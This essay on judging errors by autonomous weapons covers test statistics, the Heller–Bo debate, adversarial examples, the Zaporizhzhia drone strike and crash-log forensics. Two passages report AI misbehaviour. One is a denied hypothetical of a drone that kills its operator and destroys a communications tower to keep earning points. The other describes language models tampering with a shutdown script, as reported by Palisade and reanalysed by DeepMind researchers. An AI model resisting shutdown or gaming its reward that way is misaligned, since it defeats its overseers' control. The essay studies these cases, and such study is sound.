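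The calculation works without any knowledge of how the weapon reaches its decisions. It would work equally well for a gunner or a dog.

One wrong attack does not make the standard unreachable, but it makes the test longer:

| Wrong attacks during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 |

The engineers have to choose a row before they start. If they keep extending the test until the weapon passes, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds. The weapon also has to be considerably better than the standard to be likely to pass. A drone with a true rate of one in 20,000 is twice as good as it needs to be, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a wrong attack.

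How hard Heller's test is to pass depends on how often soldiers would wrongly attack harmless vehicles. If they would attack one in 100, then 300 trials without a wrongful attack would show that the drone does better. If they would attack one in 100,000, it would take 300,000 such trials.

### Why war breaks the sample

"Representative" means that the trials contain the same mixture of situations as the war, which is a demanding condition. Suppose 1,500 of the 30,000 trial vehicles appeared at dusk. The engineers have shown a rate below one in 10,000 for the whole mixture, but only below one in 500 for dusk. If the rocket crews start moving at dusk and the drones follow them, only the weaker figure applies. If an army moves to new terrain, there may be no relevant trials at all.

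The trials also have to be independent. Thirty flights might yield 30,000 sightings of vehicles, but the sightings on each flight share the same weather, light and roads, and often the same lorries. If low sun causes the model to make errors, it may do so all afternoon. In the worst case, the engineers have 30 independent trials and can claim only that fewer than one flight in ten will go wrong.

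Decoys cause a different problem, because random trials measure the weapon's average failure rate, while an enemy looks for the cases in which it fails. Suppose the model mistakes a bus with a certain striped tarpaulin on its roof for a launcher. Such a bus might appear once in 50,000 ordinary scenes, so the trials would probably miss it. An enemy who discovered the error could put these tarpaulins on 100 buses in a morning to make the army waste missiles and lose public support.

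Engineers would respond with an update, but the 30,000 trials were of the old model. Repeating them at 500 vehicles a day would take 60 days. If the contractor updates the model every month, no version will complete the test before it is replaced. Replaying recordings of the old trials takes only hours and will catch old mistakes that have returned. But once engineers start correcting the model against those recordings, its success on them is weaker evidence of how it will handle vehicles it has never seen. The army will therefore struggle to have a model that both keeps up with the enemy and has a long test record.

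Heller accepts that testing has limits, but argues that training soldiers has the same limits and worse ones. No army can prepare its soldiers for every situation. Machines can practise in far more situations because they don't need to sleep or see their families, and no exercise can give a soldier a realistic fear of death. This is a strong reply to anyone who rejects autonomous weapons only because tests are imperfect. It is a weaker reply to concerns about how much damage a wrong estimate can do, since a misjudged model may be running on 200 drones.

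### Bo's objections to the comparison

In a 2025 reply to Heller, Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that comparing human errors with machine errors is a mistake, partly because states have not agreed how accurate an autonomous weapon must be. She asks whether an error rate of 50 per cent would make a weapon indiscriminate, or 70 per cent.

Heller's best answer is that he needs no fixed figure, because the weapon only has to do as well as soldiers. This would work if there were only one kind of error, but Bo points out that a system can attack harmless people or fail to recognise real targets. A drone could make fewer errors of the first kind than soldiers do but more of the second. Suppose it spares ten more farmers a year but fails to recognise a launcher that then fires on a town. Somebody has to decide how to weigh these errors before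 comparing the drone with soldiers, and Heller's standard provides no way to do that.

Bo also objects that there are no reliable statistics on human errors in targeting. Heller replies that psychological research on decisions under stress indicates how soldiers are likely to err, and that armies know a lot about how accurately soldiers shoot. Neither kind of evidence gives the rate at which soldiers choose the wrong target in a particular situation.

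Lewis's figures do not show how often soldiers misidentify targets. Misidentification could cause half of all civilian casualties whether soldiers make a mistake in every tenth attack or every thousandth. He also reports that friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties (19 of 109) in the main phase of the 2003 Iraq war. At least ten Marines died in one mistaken air attack at Nasiriyah. If the 19 are deaths and include those Marines, that attack accounts for more than half of them, so the figure is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

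Trabucco and Heller (2022) acknowledged this gap in *Beyond the Ban*, writing that systematic comparison of autonomous weapons and soldiers was "completely absent" from the debate. Heller's principle can survive the gap because the burden of proof is on the state. A state that lacks figures for its soldiers cannot show that its drone matches them, and so may not use it. A government that followed the principle would therefore have to keep many opaque weapons out of use for now, much as the third group wants.

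Bo objects that human and machine errors cannot be separated. People label the training data and choose the targets, and machines then shape what people see and decide. One source told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender, an Israeli AI system, had marked for bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. If the target was the wrong man, it is unclear whether to count the error as Lavender's or the source's.

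Lieutenant White's death in his Hornet is similarly difficult to classify when compiling error rates, because it could count as either human or machine error. Lewis lists it among his examples of fallible human judgement, because the operator had not checked the track and an early-warning aircraft had identified the jet as friendly. But the Patriot had misclassified the jet and fired automatically.

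Heller answers first that some armies use autonomous weapons as direct replacements for soldiers, citing Ukraine. His second answer is that where people and machines work together, only evidence can show whether the machine helps. People may trust a bad system too much, but they may also ignore a good one, in which case keeping them involved leads to more deaths.

A simpler answer is to compare whole units. An army could put some units through an exercise with the new system and others without it, and count the wrong attacks in each group. Nobody would need to decide whether a person or a machine caused any particular error. This would be harder in a real war, since commanders would probably give the two kinds of unit different missions.

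Finally, Bo argues that the law of war requires judgement about context as well as the ability to recognise objects. Heller replies that the law mostly depends on things anyone can see, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag. He concedes exceptions, including a case of two boys with toy guns. The lorry driver would be another, because he wore no uniform and had hidden his radio. This is a problem for Heller's argument because an opaque model is most useful when visible signs are missing, which is also when the law's simple categories help least in checking its answer.

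### Results beyond the single strike

Better results would not change some critics' minds. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, takes no position on whether autonomous weapons can outperform people, because the argument is meant to apply either way. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, doubt that comparing machines with people is useful, and stress that machines do not understand what a life is worth. Heller asks how this lack of understanding would lead to more deaths. He sees no moral case against the machines if their unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than soldiers' predictable ones. Critics who think some ways of killing are wrong in themselves will not accept that the number of civilian deaths is the only question.

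Heller calls another objection the most persuasive one: governments may go to war more readily if machines replace their soldiers. He adds that a weapon which spares civilians makes war easier still. If a drone halves the number of wrongful deaths per strike but its owner carries out three times as many strikes, wrongful deaths rise by 50 per cent. Heller answers that most weapons of the past century have also made war easier, so the objection applies to modern warfare as a whole. That is true, but because he judges weapons by their results, he must still count the additional deaths.

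## Why error gets harder to recognise as systems become more capable

Anyone comparing the error rates of drones and soldiers first has to decide which strikes were errors, as does an engineer looking for a fault or a general deciding whether to recall 200 drones. This is fairly easy with a weak system, because almost all of its odd actions are mistakes. It is harder with a more capable system, because it makes fewer mistakes and some of its odd actions turn out to be right.

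### What the model was supposed to do

Nobody can call a strike a malfunction unless a specification covers it. The Patriot's programmers had a specification for its clock. The makers of a learned model instead have a set of labelled training pictures, a score for training to maximise, and a broad statement of purpose, such as "attack only launchers and vehicles working with them".

None of these gives the right answer for one particular lorry at dusk. The labels apply only to the training pictures, and the score is an average. The statement of purpose covers the lorry, but applying it requires knowing whether the driver was working with the rocket crews, which may be the point in dispute. The question of whether the drone departed from its specification may therefore have no answer.

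Researchers who measure AI errors face the same difficulty. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study of how language models fail, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) mostly used tasks with known right answers, because a systematic error exists only relative to a target. For open-ended safety questions, which had no answer key, they measured only how much a model's answers varied between attempts.

Even without a full specification, engineers can distinguish several reasons why a model does something nobody wanted. One is that it was trained to maximise a badly designed score. Suppose engineers train the drone in simulation and give it a point for every launcher it destroys, but deduct nothing for destroying lorries. The highest-scoring strategy is then to attack anything that might be a launcher. This is the same mistake as in the staff officer's bad rule, but here it is in the score.

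The score may instead be fine while the model generalises wrongly from its training. Until the harvest began, for example, the model that relied on tyre tracks would score as well as one that relied on launch tubes.

Or the model may be inconsistent. Because of camera noise, it might have scored the same lorry 0.96 in one frame and 0.88 in the next, and the drone happened to act on the first.

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is inconsistent. They count the bad score and the wrong generalisation as two parts of bias. They believe the scores in their own tasks were sound, but they worry that a bad score will eventually cause most of the remaining error. More capable models may generalise better and behave more consistently, but they will still optimise for the score they were given. The researchers did not test this prediction.

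The best-known example of a badly designed score is a story about a simulation that never took place. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that had learned in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. In his story, the operator sometimes forbade a strike, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator (quoted in Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied*). When its trainers taught it not to attack the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried his orders.

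The Air Force denied running any such simulation and called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the idea came from outside the military. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story is therefore no evidence of how real drones behave, but it is a useful exercise in classification. The imaginary drone failed disastrously by any human standard, yet it performed perfectly according to its score, and an engineer searching its code for a fault would find nothing. The trainers' correction also failed, because it covered only the one bad strategy they had seen. The story assumes a drone that learns from the results of whole missions, including what happens when an operator says no. A model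 that only learns to label pictures could not discover that operators were lowering its score.

### How often a surprise is an error

An operator who sees a drone turn towards an unlikely target has only a few seconds to decide whether to stop it, so she cannot wait for engineers to classify the cause. She knows only that she did not expect the turn, and from that she has to judge how likely it is that the drone is wrong.

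Suppose that every error a system makes surprises its operator. In every 1,000 acts, a weak system makes 100 errors and performs one act that is correct but surprising. A strong system makes only one error but performs ten acts that are correct but surprising, because it picks up signals that people miss. These rates are invented.

| Per 1,000 acts | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 1 |
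| Correct acts that surprise the operator | 1 | 10 |
| All surprises | 101 | 11 |
| Share of surprises that are errors | 99% | 9% |

The share in the last row is *e*/(*e* + *u*), where *e* is the number of errors and *u* is the number of correct surprises. The strong system is a hundred times more reliable, but when it does something strange, the operator has much less reason to think it has made a mistake.

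The increase from one correct surprise to ten is an assumption, but even if the strong system produced just one per 1,000 acts, as the weak one does, errors would still fall to half of all surprises. The share would stay at 99 per cent only if correct surprises became rarer as fast as errors did, which could happen if operators learned to anticipate the system's methods by studying them.

The assumption that every error surprises the operator is more doubtful. A bundle of pipes at dusk may look like launch tubes to her as well, and then the drone's dive will not surprise her. If only half of errors surprise anyone, errors make up 98 per cent of surprising acts by the weak system and about 5 per cent of those by the strong one. The other half go unnoticed, which is 50 errors per 1,000 acts for the weak system and one per 2,000 for the strong one. Unnoticed errors may well be overrepresented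 among those that survive long training, since testers find and correct the obvious ones first.

Suppose the operator stops every surprising strike. In 1,000 acts, she stops the weak system 101 times and is right 100 times, but she stops the strong system 11 times and is right only once. If she finds out afterwards who was right, she will soon learn to overrule the weak system and leave the strong one alone. The chance that the strong system's first five surprising strikes are all correct is (10/11)^5, or 62 per cent. Most operators would therefore see several surprising strikes proved correct before they saw an error, and might well trust the system enough to let that error through.

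Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a similar danger, listing too much trust in AI output among the reasons failures in the field go undetected, especially under stress or in unfamiliar conditions. They argue that this is a risk but do not measure how often operators overrule a weapon.

An operator may still be right to stop a strike that has a 9 per cent chance of being an error. Stopping all 11 surprising strikes prevents one wrongful attack and loses ten correct ones, which is worthwhile if the wrongful attack would be more than ten times as bad as losing a correct one. Many people would say that killing an innocent farmer is that much worse than letting an enemy helper drive away, but they might answer differently if the helper's next message would direct rockets at a town. Someone who wants to ban unexplained weapons and someone who judges weapons by their results could accept every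 figure in the table and still disagree about how much worse a wrongful attack is.

If an army decides that its operators should stop every surprising strike, doing so will look foolish ten times out of eleven. Few people will keep doing it for long without strict orders.

### Move 37

Experts have already had to judge a strong system's surprising actions, though in a board game. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026), who led the team that built AlphaGo, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later, and that the move proved decisive. DeepMind had put the chance of a human playing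 it at one in 10,000, according to a statement reproduced on the website History of Information. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as just a machine for calculating probabilities until one of its moves convinced him that it was creative.

Three days later, in the fourth game, AlphaGo made a real mistake in answering Lee's brilliant 78th move. The program's estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70 per cent after the error and collapsed only at move 87, according to WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016). An operator using that estimate to decide whether to step in would have seen nothing wrong for eight moves. Even AlphaGo's makers could not explain the loss at first. "We're not sure what happened yet," Hassabis said afterwards, according to Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*.

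In the fifth game, it was less clear whether AlphaGo had made a mistake. One commentator thought that move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in the fourth game. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, says that an early move looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new one. AlphaGo's win does not settle the question, because a strong player can win despite a bad move.

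These moves became famous because they were unusual, so they can't be used to estimate how often a surprising move is an error. They do show that experts who have devoted their lives to a game can misjudge one surprising move and correctly judge another.

Go players, however, had several advantages over an army. The rules determine who has won. Each game is fully recorded, so anyone can set up the position before move 37 and study it for years, with the help of stronger programs. Players also learn from the games. Google quotes a commentator who said after the fourth game that people had begun to rethink moves they used to regard as bad. As experts learn to understand such moves, correct moves can surprise them less often.

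There is no final score to show whether the lorry driver was a lawful target. His radio burned with him, his neighbours say he was a farmer, and the rocket crews cannot be questioned. If the rocket fire stops after his death, that may be because the crews have moved or run out of rockets. Quite possibly, nobody will ever establish what he was doing.

An army in this position can't fill in the table above for its own drones. Suppose the strong system makes its 11 surprising strikes, ten of them correct, and proof survives for only three of the ten. Although only one strike was an error, the army could honestly report eight errors if it counts every unproven strike as one, or none if it presumes the dead were enemies until somebody proves otherwise.

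The operator learns even less from the strikes she stops, because the lorry drives away and usually nobody finds out where it was going. Without feedback, she may never form the sensible habits described above and will probably keep whatever attitude to the machine she brought from training.

### Running the same case again

Engineers who don't know who the driver was can still rerun the model on the same data to see whether its output changes. After a real strike, they may not be able to recover enough data to do this. If they can, and the output varies from run to run, chance played a part in the strike. If the output stays the same, the cause is more stable.

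Hägele and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. They split a model's error using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when a model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

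A yes-or-no decision makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose the lorry is harmless, and count an attack as 1 and holding fire as 0. If the model attacks in a share *p* of the runs, its average answer is *p*, so bias² is *p*² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to *p*, the error rate. Two models can have the same error rate and very different error-incoherence:

| Behaviour towards 100 harmless lorries | Error rate | Error-incoherence |
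|---|---|---|
| Attacks the same ten lorries in every run and never attacks the others | 10% | 0 |
| Attacks each lorry in one run out of ten | 10% | 0.9 |

With the first model, an engineer would look for what the ten lorries have in common. With the second, she might have the drone look at each lorry several times and act on the average.

The study tested the 2025 language models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about safety. The researchers generally ran each question at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice tests, they used a version of the formula based on probabilities instead of squared distances, and other versions gave similar results.

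In every task and for every leading model the researchers tested, errors were more incoherent the longer the model reasoned or the more actions it took. This is partly because models spend longer on harder questions. But the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all kinds of question. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

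The researchers also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In a survey, one group of respondents ranked people, animals, organisations and AI systems by intelligence, and another group ranked them by incoherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as more incoherent, though this is only evidence of how people see them.

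Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, rerunning a case should expose many errors in long, difficult missions, because they will often not recur.

This finding may not carry over to a drone's targeting model, which scores an image without a long chain of reasoning. It would apply better to a system that plans a mission through hundreds of steps. The language models in the study are also well behind today's. High error-incoherence does not mean that a model has become more erratic overall, because it describes only the errors that remain, and a better model makes fewer of them.

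Averaging helps with errors of this kind. When the researchers combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini to the same science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. A drone could average its scores over 32 frames before it dives. But the researchers point out that a system acting in the world usually can't reset the situation and try again, and a missile is a clear example.

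### What repetition leaves open

Running the case again identifies chance fairly well, but it does little to separate the other possible causes:

| Cause of a surprising strike | Likely result with the same data |
|---|---|
| Defect in the code | Usually the same |
| Bad rule or bad score | The same |
| Wrong generalisation from training | The same |
| Correct inference from signals people missed | The same |
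| Random inconsistency | Different |

Perfect repetition doesn't show whether a machine had good reasons for what it did or was defective. The clock error at Dhahran would have recurred in every Patriot that ran for 100 hours, but the radio bursts would also produce the same high score each time without any defect.

A change in the system's answer between runs also doesn't show whether the software is defective. Some coding defects appear only when two messages arrive in a particular order, which might happen in one run out of a thousand. But a model's scores can also be reasonable in a close case and still vary enough to change the decision. If the score varies between 0.94 and 0.96 and the threshold for attack is 0.95, the drone will attack in some runs and hold fire in others.

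The missing specification also makes bias hard to measure. To calculate bias, engineers need the right answer, so they have to know whether the driver was helping the rocket crews. They can calculate variance without this knowledge, so an army can always carry out that half of the test, but it detects only random error.

Many image models involve no randomness after training, so the same picture always produces the same score. Engineers therefore learn nothing from repeating a test unless they change something, for example by tilting the picture slightly or training new copies of the model from different starting weights. Researchers have used both methods to study a strange kind of error in image models.

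### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. Faint changes to a picture of a dog can make a good model label it a cat with great confidence. This looks like a clear error, and researchers long tended to treat such cases as aberrations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many adversarial examples come from real patterns in the data that people can't see.

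In their main experiment, the researchers took ordinary training pictures and randomly picked a new label for each. They altered each picture very slightly until an existing model gave it the new label. For example, a picture of a dog that the model now classified as a cat went into a new training set under the label "cat". Nearly all the labels in this set looked wrong to a person. The researchers then trained a new model on the set and tested it on ordinary pictures with ordinary labels.

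A harsher version of the experiment replaced each class label with a fixed alternative, so that every picture of a dog might be labelled a cat. The visible features were then consistently paired with the wrong class, and a model that relied on them would do badly in the test.

| Pictures used for training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
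| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would score 10 per cent. The new models scored much higher, although a person would have learned nothing useful from their training pictures. The faint alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats and help to identify them.

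Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a model than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. The answer "cat" is wrong for the altered dog, but the model reached it by the same method that gives it correct answers on thousands of ordinary pictures, and training rewarded that method. Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation of their answers can be both understandable to people and faithful to the model. This would be a serious obstacle to any rule requiring weapons to be explainable.

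People may be able to recognise these patterns to some extent. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given them. They did well above chance for most of the images. However, guessing a machine's answer from a list of labels is much easier than spotting the pattern unprompted.

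Some adversarial examples do not depend on real patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019, citing examples that Preetum Nakkiran had built to avoid such patterns. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common each kind is. They first repeated the 2019 experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0 per cent accuracy with random labels and 33.4 per cent with fixed ones. The original finding therefore holds up, though less strongly in the harsher, fixed-label version.

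Next they trained four more copies of the model under attack, differing only in their random starting weights. An alteration that affects a real pattern should change these copies' answers too. If it fools only the original model, it probably exploits a quirk of that model's weights, and the researchers call such an attack an adversarial bug. In the table, an attack counts as a bug if it moved the copies' answers less than a tenth as far as they would move between ordinary pictures of the two classes.

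| Largest change to any pixel, on a scale of 255 | Share of successful attacks that were bugs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks mostly exploit quirks of one model, while stronger ones almost always change real patterns. Small random changes to the picture also help to distinguish attacks that exploit quirks from those that change real patterns. When the researchers flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the pictures, about 86 per cent of those designed to fool only one copy of the model went back to the correct label, while ordinary adversarial pictures kept the wrong label about 95 per cent of the time.

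Crawford and colleagues add that there is probably no sharp line between the two kinds, and that their method works only if separately trained copies learn much the same things. They tested it on small pictures of objects and house numbers, which are very different from drone video.

If a drone gives a lorry a score of 0.96 but four sister models disagree, or the score collapses when the picture is tilted by two degrees, an army has good reason to hold fire. If all five models agree from every angle, the drone has probably found a real pattern, but that pattern could be deep tyre tracks. Five models trained on the same spring pictures would all learn to rely on deep tyre tracks, and would all make the same error at harvest time.

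Engineers can also train a model to resist small alterations, which makes it rely less on patterns that people can't see. In the experiments by Crawford and colleagues, this raised accuracy under the strongest attack in the table from 0.7 to 61.6 per cent, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 94.1 to 87.8 per cent. A drone trained this way might surprise its operators less often. It would probably also make more ordinary mistakes, and if its makers applied the same training to the radio data, it might never have detected the driver.

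## What investigators can establish after a strike

After the strike on the farm lorry, investigators would have four explanations to choose from: a recycled track number, a bad rule, pipes that looked like launch tubes, and a well-founded inference from radio bursts. An eyewitness and a bare log would not help them choose. They would need better evidence, which comes in roughly five kinds, from strongest to weakest: the drone's code and settings, its full logs, replays of the scene, maps of which inputs influenced the model, and any reasons the system recorded.

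### Code and settings

Investigators should start with an exact copy of what the drone was running, including the program, model weights, mission file and operator settings. A copy that differs by even one library update is not good enough. Engineers can compare versions using checksums, which are short codes calculated from files that change if anything in the file changes.

With such a copy, anyone can read the officer's rule about long vehicles and see whether the operator lowered the attack threshold from 0.95 to 0.85. A programmer can also find the lines of code that give an old track number to a new vehicle. Those lines prove only that the mix-up could happen, so investigators need the log to learn whether it happened on that flight.

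Investigators can establish less from a learned model. Its files usually include a list of categories, such as "launcher" and "bus", which shows what its makers wanted it to find. The files also contain the weights, but investigators cannot tell from them why the model produced a score of 0.96. Investigators in Ukraine worked with roughly this kind of evidence in the summer of 2026.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

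On 6 July, about six small Russian drones flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia in southeastern Ukraine. Their operators had sent the drones, cheap fixed-wing Molniyas, towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One missed the station, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. Ukraine's state news agency had at first reported two dead and nine injured (Outlook India, 2026).

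Seven weeks later, The New York Times published an investigation into the strike, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). The article reported that people had chosen the petrol station but had let the drone's software choose the exact target. Its sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

The team found video cameras but no antennas on the drones, and air defence officials had detected no radio signals from the group. The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, so the investigators could open the terrain images that the drones used to follow landmarks and read in the code what kinds of object their makers had trained them to attack. These included propane tanks and petrol stations, according to Antena 3's *Minicomputere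 fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*.

The missing antenna rules out a pilot steering by radio, but it does not show that the drone chose its own target, since a drone flying to preset coordinates needs no antenna either. The code is strong evidence that it did, because a drone that only flies to coordinates has no use for software that recognises propane tanks. Hindustan Times points out that a drone that picks its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one whose operator picks it. Only the software and the human decision differ, so without the unencrypted module the investigators could have done little more than suspect that the drone chose its own target.

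If their account is accurate, it shows what class of target the drone was built to attack, but not what the drone was doing in its last seconds. Kramer's sources inferred from its training and destination that it was "most likely" aiming for propane tanks. It may have locked on to a tank, or it may still have been following landmarks when it hit the wall.

Nor does anyone outside Russia seem to know why it missed. The drone failed to clear the building on its approach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, while The Insider writes that it failed to manoeuvre around it. These are descriptions of the crash, and several causes would fit them:

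- The terrain images could have been out of date, or too coarse to show the building's height.
- The drone could have had no means of avoiding obstacles at all.
- A gust of wind or damage from ground fire could have pushed it off course.
- The model could have mistaken something on the building for a tank.

Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defences now include plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, though it is unclear whether any were there in July. The three deaths resulted from a malfunction if the drone hit the wall because its obstacle-avoidance software failed, but from a specification error if it had no such software because nobody had asked for it. A log of the drone's positions, camera frames and scores would probably show which happened, but Ukraine has not published one.

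The evidence also varies in how many people have checked it.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Drones recovered in the city contained Jetson Orin computers | Ukrainian officials, Times photographs and Nvidia, which identified the computers in them |
| The code listed propane tanks as targets | Ukrainian officials and the specialists who read it |
| The drone that killed the three people carried this system | Ukrainian officials |
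| It was choosing its own target when it crashed | An inference by the officials and experts |

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, although reporters saw debris from two other drones. According to Antena 3's summary of a second Times report, Ukraine's security service showed reporters two damaged guidance systems, and air defence officials said that a drone with one of these systems had carried out the fatal attack. They could have meant one of those two units or another of the same type. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of this.

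The hardware is real, and the account is consistent with the other Russian drones that Ukraine has taken apart, but Ukrainian officials have an obvious interest in a story about Russian autonomous weapons. Ukraine could strengthen its claim about the software by letting foreign engineers copy the module and read the code.

### Logs

The best public example of what a log can do comes from a civilian accident. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reanalysed 48 reports on the crash, including those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's records allowed investigators to reconstruct its last six seconds:

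| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The system detected Herzberg, then switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.5 seconds before | It classed her as "other", treated her as stationary and adjusted its path slightly |
| 1.2 seconds before | It classed her as a bicycle and registered an emergency, which started a one-second delay meant to filter out false alarms |
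| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ended and an alarm sounded |
| 0.7 seconds after | The person monitoring the car braked |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it lost access to the object's earlier positions, so it could never determine that she was walking into the car's lane. Investigators could not have discovered this by examining the damaged car, and reading the code alone would not have shown them that it mattered that night.

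Investigators cannot tell from the log why the classification kept changing, because the log records the learned model's outputs but not how the model produced them. In the lorry case, a full log would let them spot the recycled track number at once, because the same number would jump from the barn to the road. It would be much less help in distinguishing the misread pipes from the sound inference, since both would appear as a score of 0.96. The log would include the radio data only if the drone's designers had decided to save it.

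A weapon's log also has to survive. Uber's car was available to investigators after its crash, but a loitering drone's log is destroyed when the drone explodes. The drone could send a copy home by radio during the flight, but armies want autonomous drones partly because they can fly without a radio link. A crash-proof recorder would add weight and cost to a cheap aircraft, and it would usually land in enemy territory. The army would then want to encrypt the log, which would prevent anyone outside the army from reading it.

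### Replaying the scene

If investigators have both the software and the recorded inputs, they can rerun the software on those inputs. An exact repeat shows only whether chance played a part. They learn more by changing one thing at a time, for instance by painting the pipes out of the picture. If the score then falls from 0.96 to 0.30, the pipes had raised it.

If the score does not fall, the pipes may still have mattered. Suppose that either the pipes or the radio bursts were enough to take the lorry over the threshold:

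| Input to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | 0.96 |
| Pipes removed | 0.96 |
| Radio bursts removed | 0.96 |
| Both removed | 0.20 |

Someone who changed only one feature at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Testing combinations avoids this mistake, but ten features can be removed in 1,023 combinations, and the investigators still have to think of the right ten. Painting out the pipes may also leave a smudge unlike anything in the training pictures, and the new score would then be partly due to the smudge.

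Investigators can also use replays to examine what would have prevented a death, though the answer may depend on small assumptions. When Uber's car registered the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 39 miles an hour, or 17.4 metres a second, and was about 21 metres away. If it had immediately braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached Herzberg's path about 0.8 seconds later than it did. The police calculated that she needed to walk another 2.1 feet to be clear, which takes about half a second, so she would have lived. But if the brakes had needed 0.3 seconds to take hold, the car would have arrived only about 0.3 seconds later and hit her at about 20 miles an hour. The one-second delay is partly to blame under either assumption, but it is clear that she would have lived without it only if the brakes took hold instantly.

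When a system takes orders in ordinary language, investigators can also test an explanation of its behaviour by changing the orders and running it again. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some language models had tampered with a script that would have switched them off before they finished a set of problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They suspected that the models had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and had given priority to the wrong one, although the behaviour looked like an instinct for survival. When they rewrote the instructions to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped tampering.

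Investigators could use the same method on a planning system that kept assigning targets after a recall order. If the system stops once the order states that recall overrides the mission, the earlier wording was probably at fault. If it continues, they can rule out that explanation, but they still have not found a motive. Palisade later reported that some other models still interfered when explicitly told not to, so investigators should not assume that a result for one model applies to another.

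### Maps of what mattered

Engineers who do not know what to change can use a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a model's answer. In the picture of the lorry, it might highlight the ends of the pipes, which would suggest that the model had mistaken them for launch tubes.

These maps can look convincing even when they don't reflect what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. A map that explains the model should change when the model loses everything it has learned. Some methods passed this test, but with some popular ones the maps hardly changed, because those methods mostly traced the outlines of objects in the picture.

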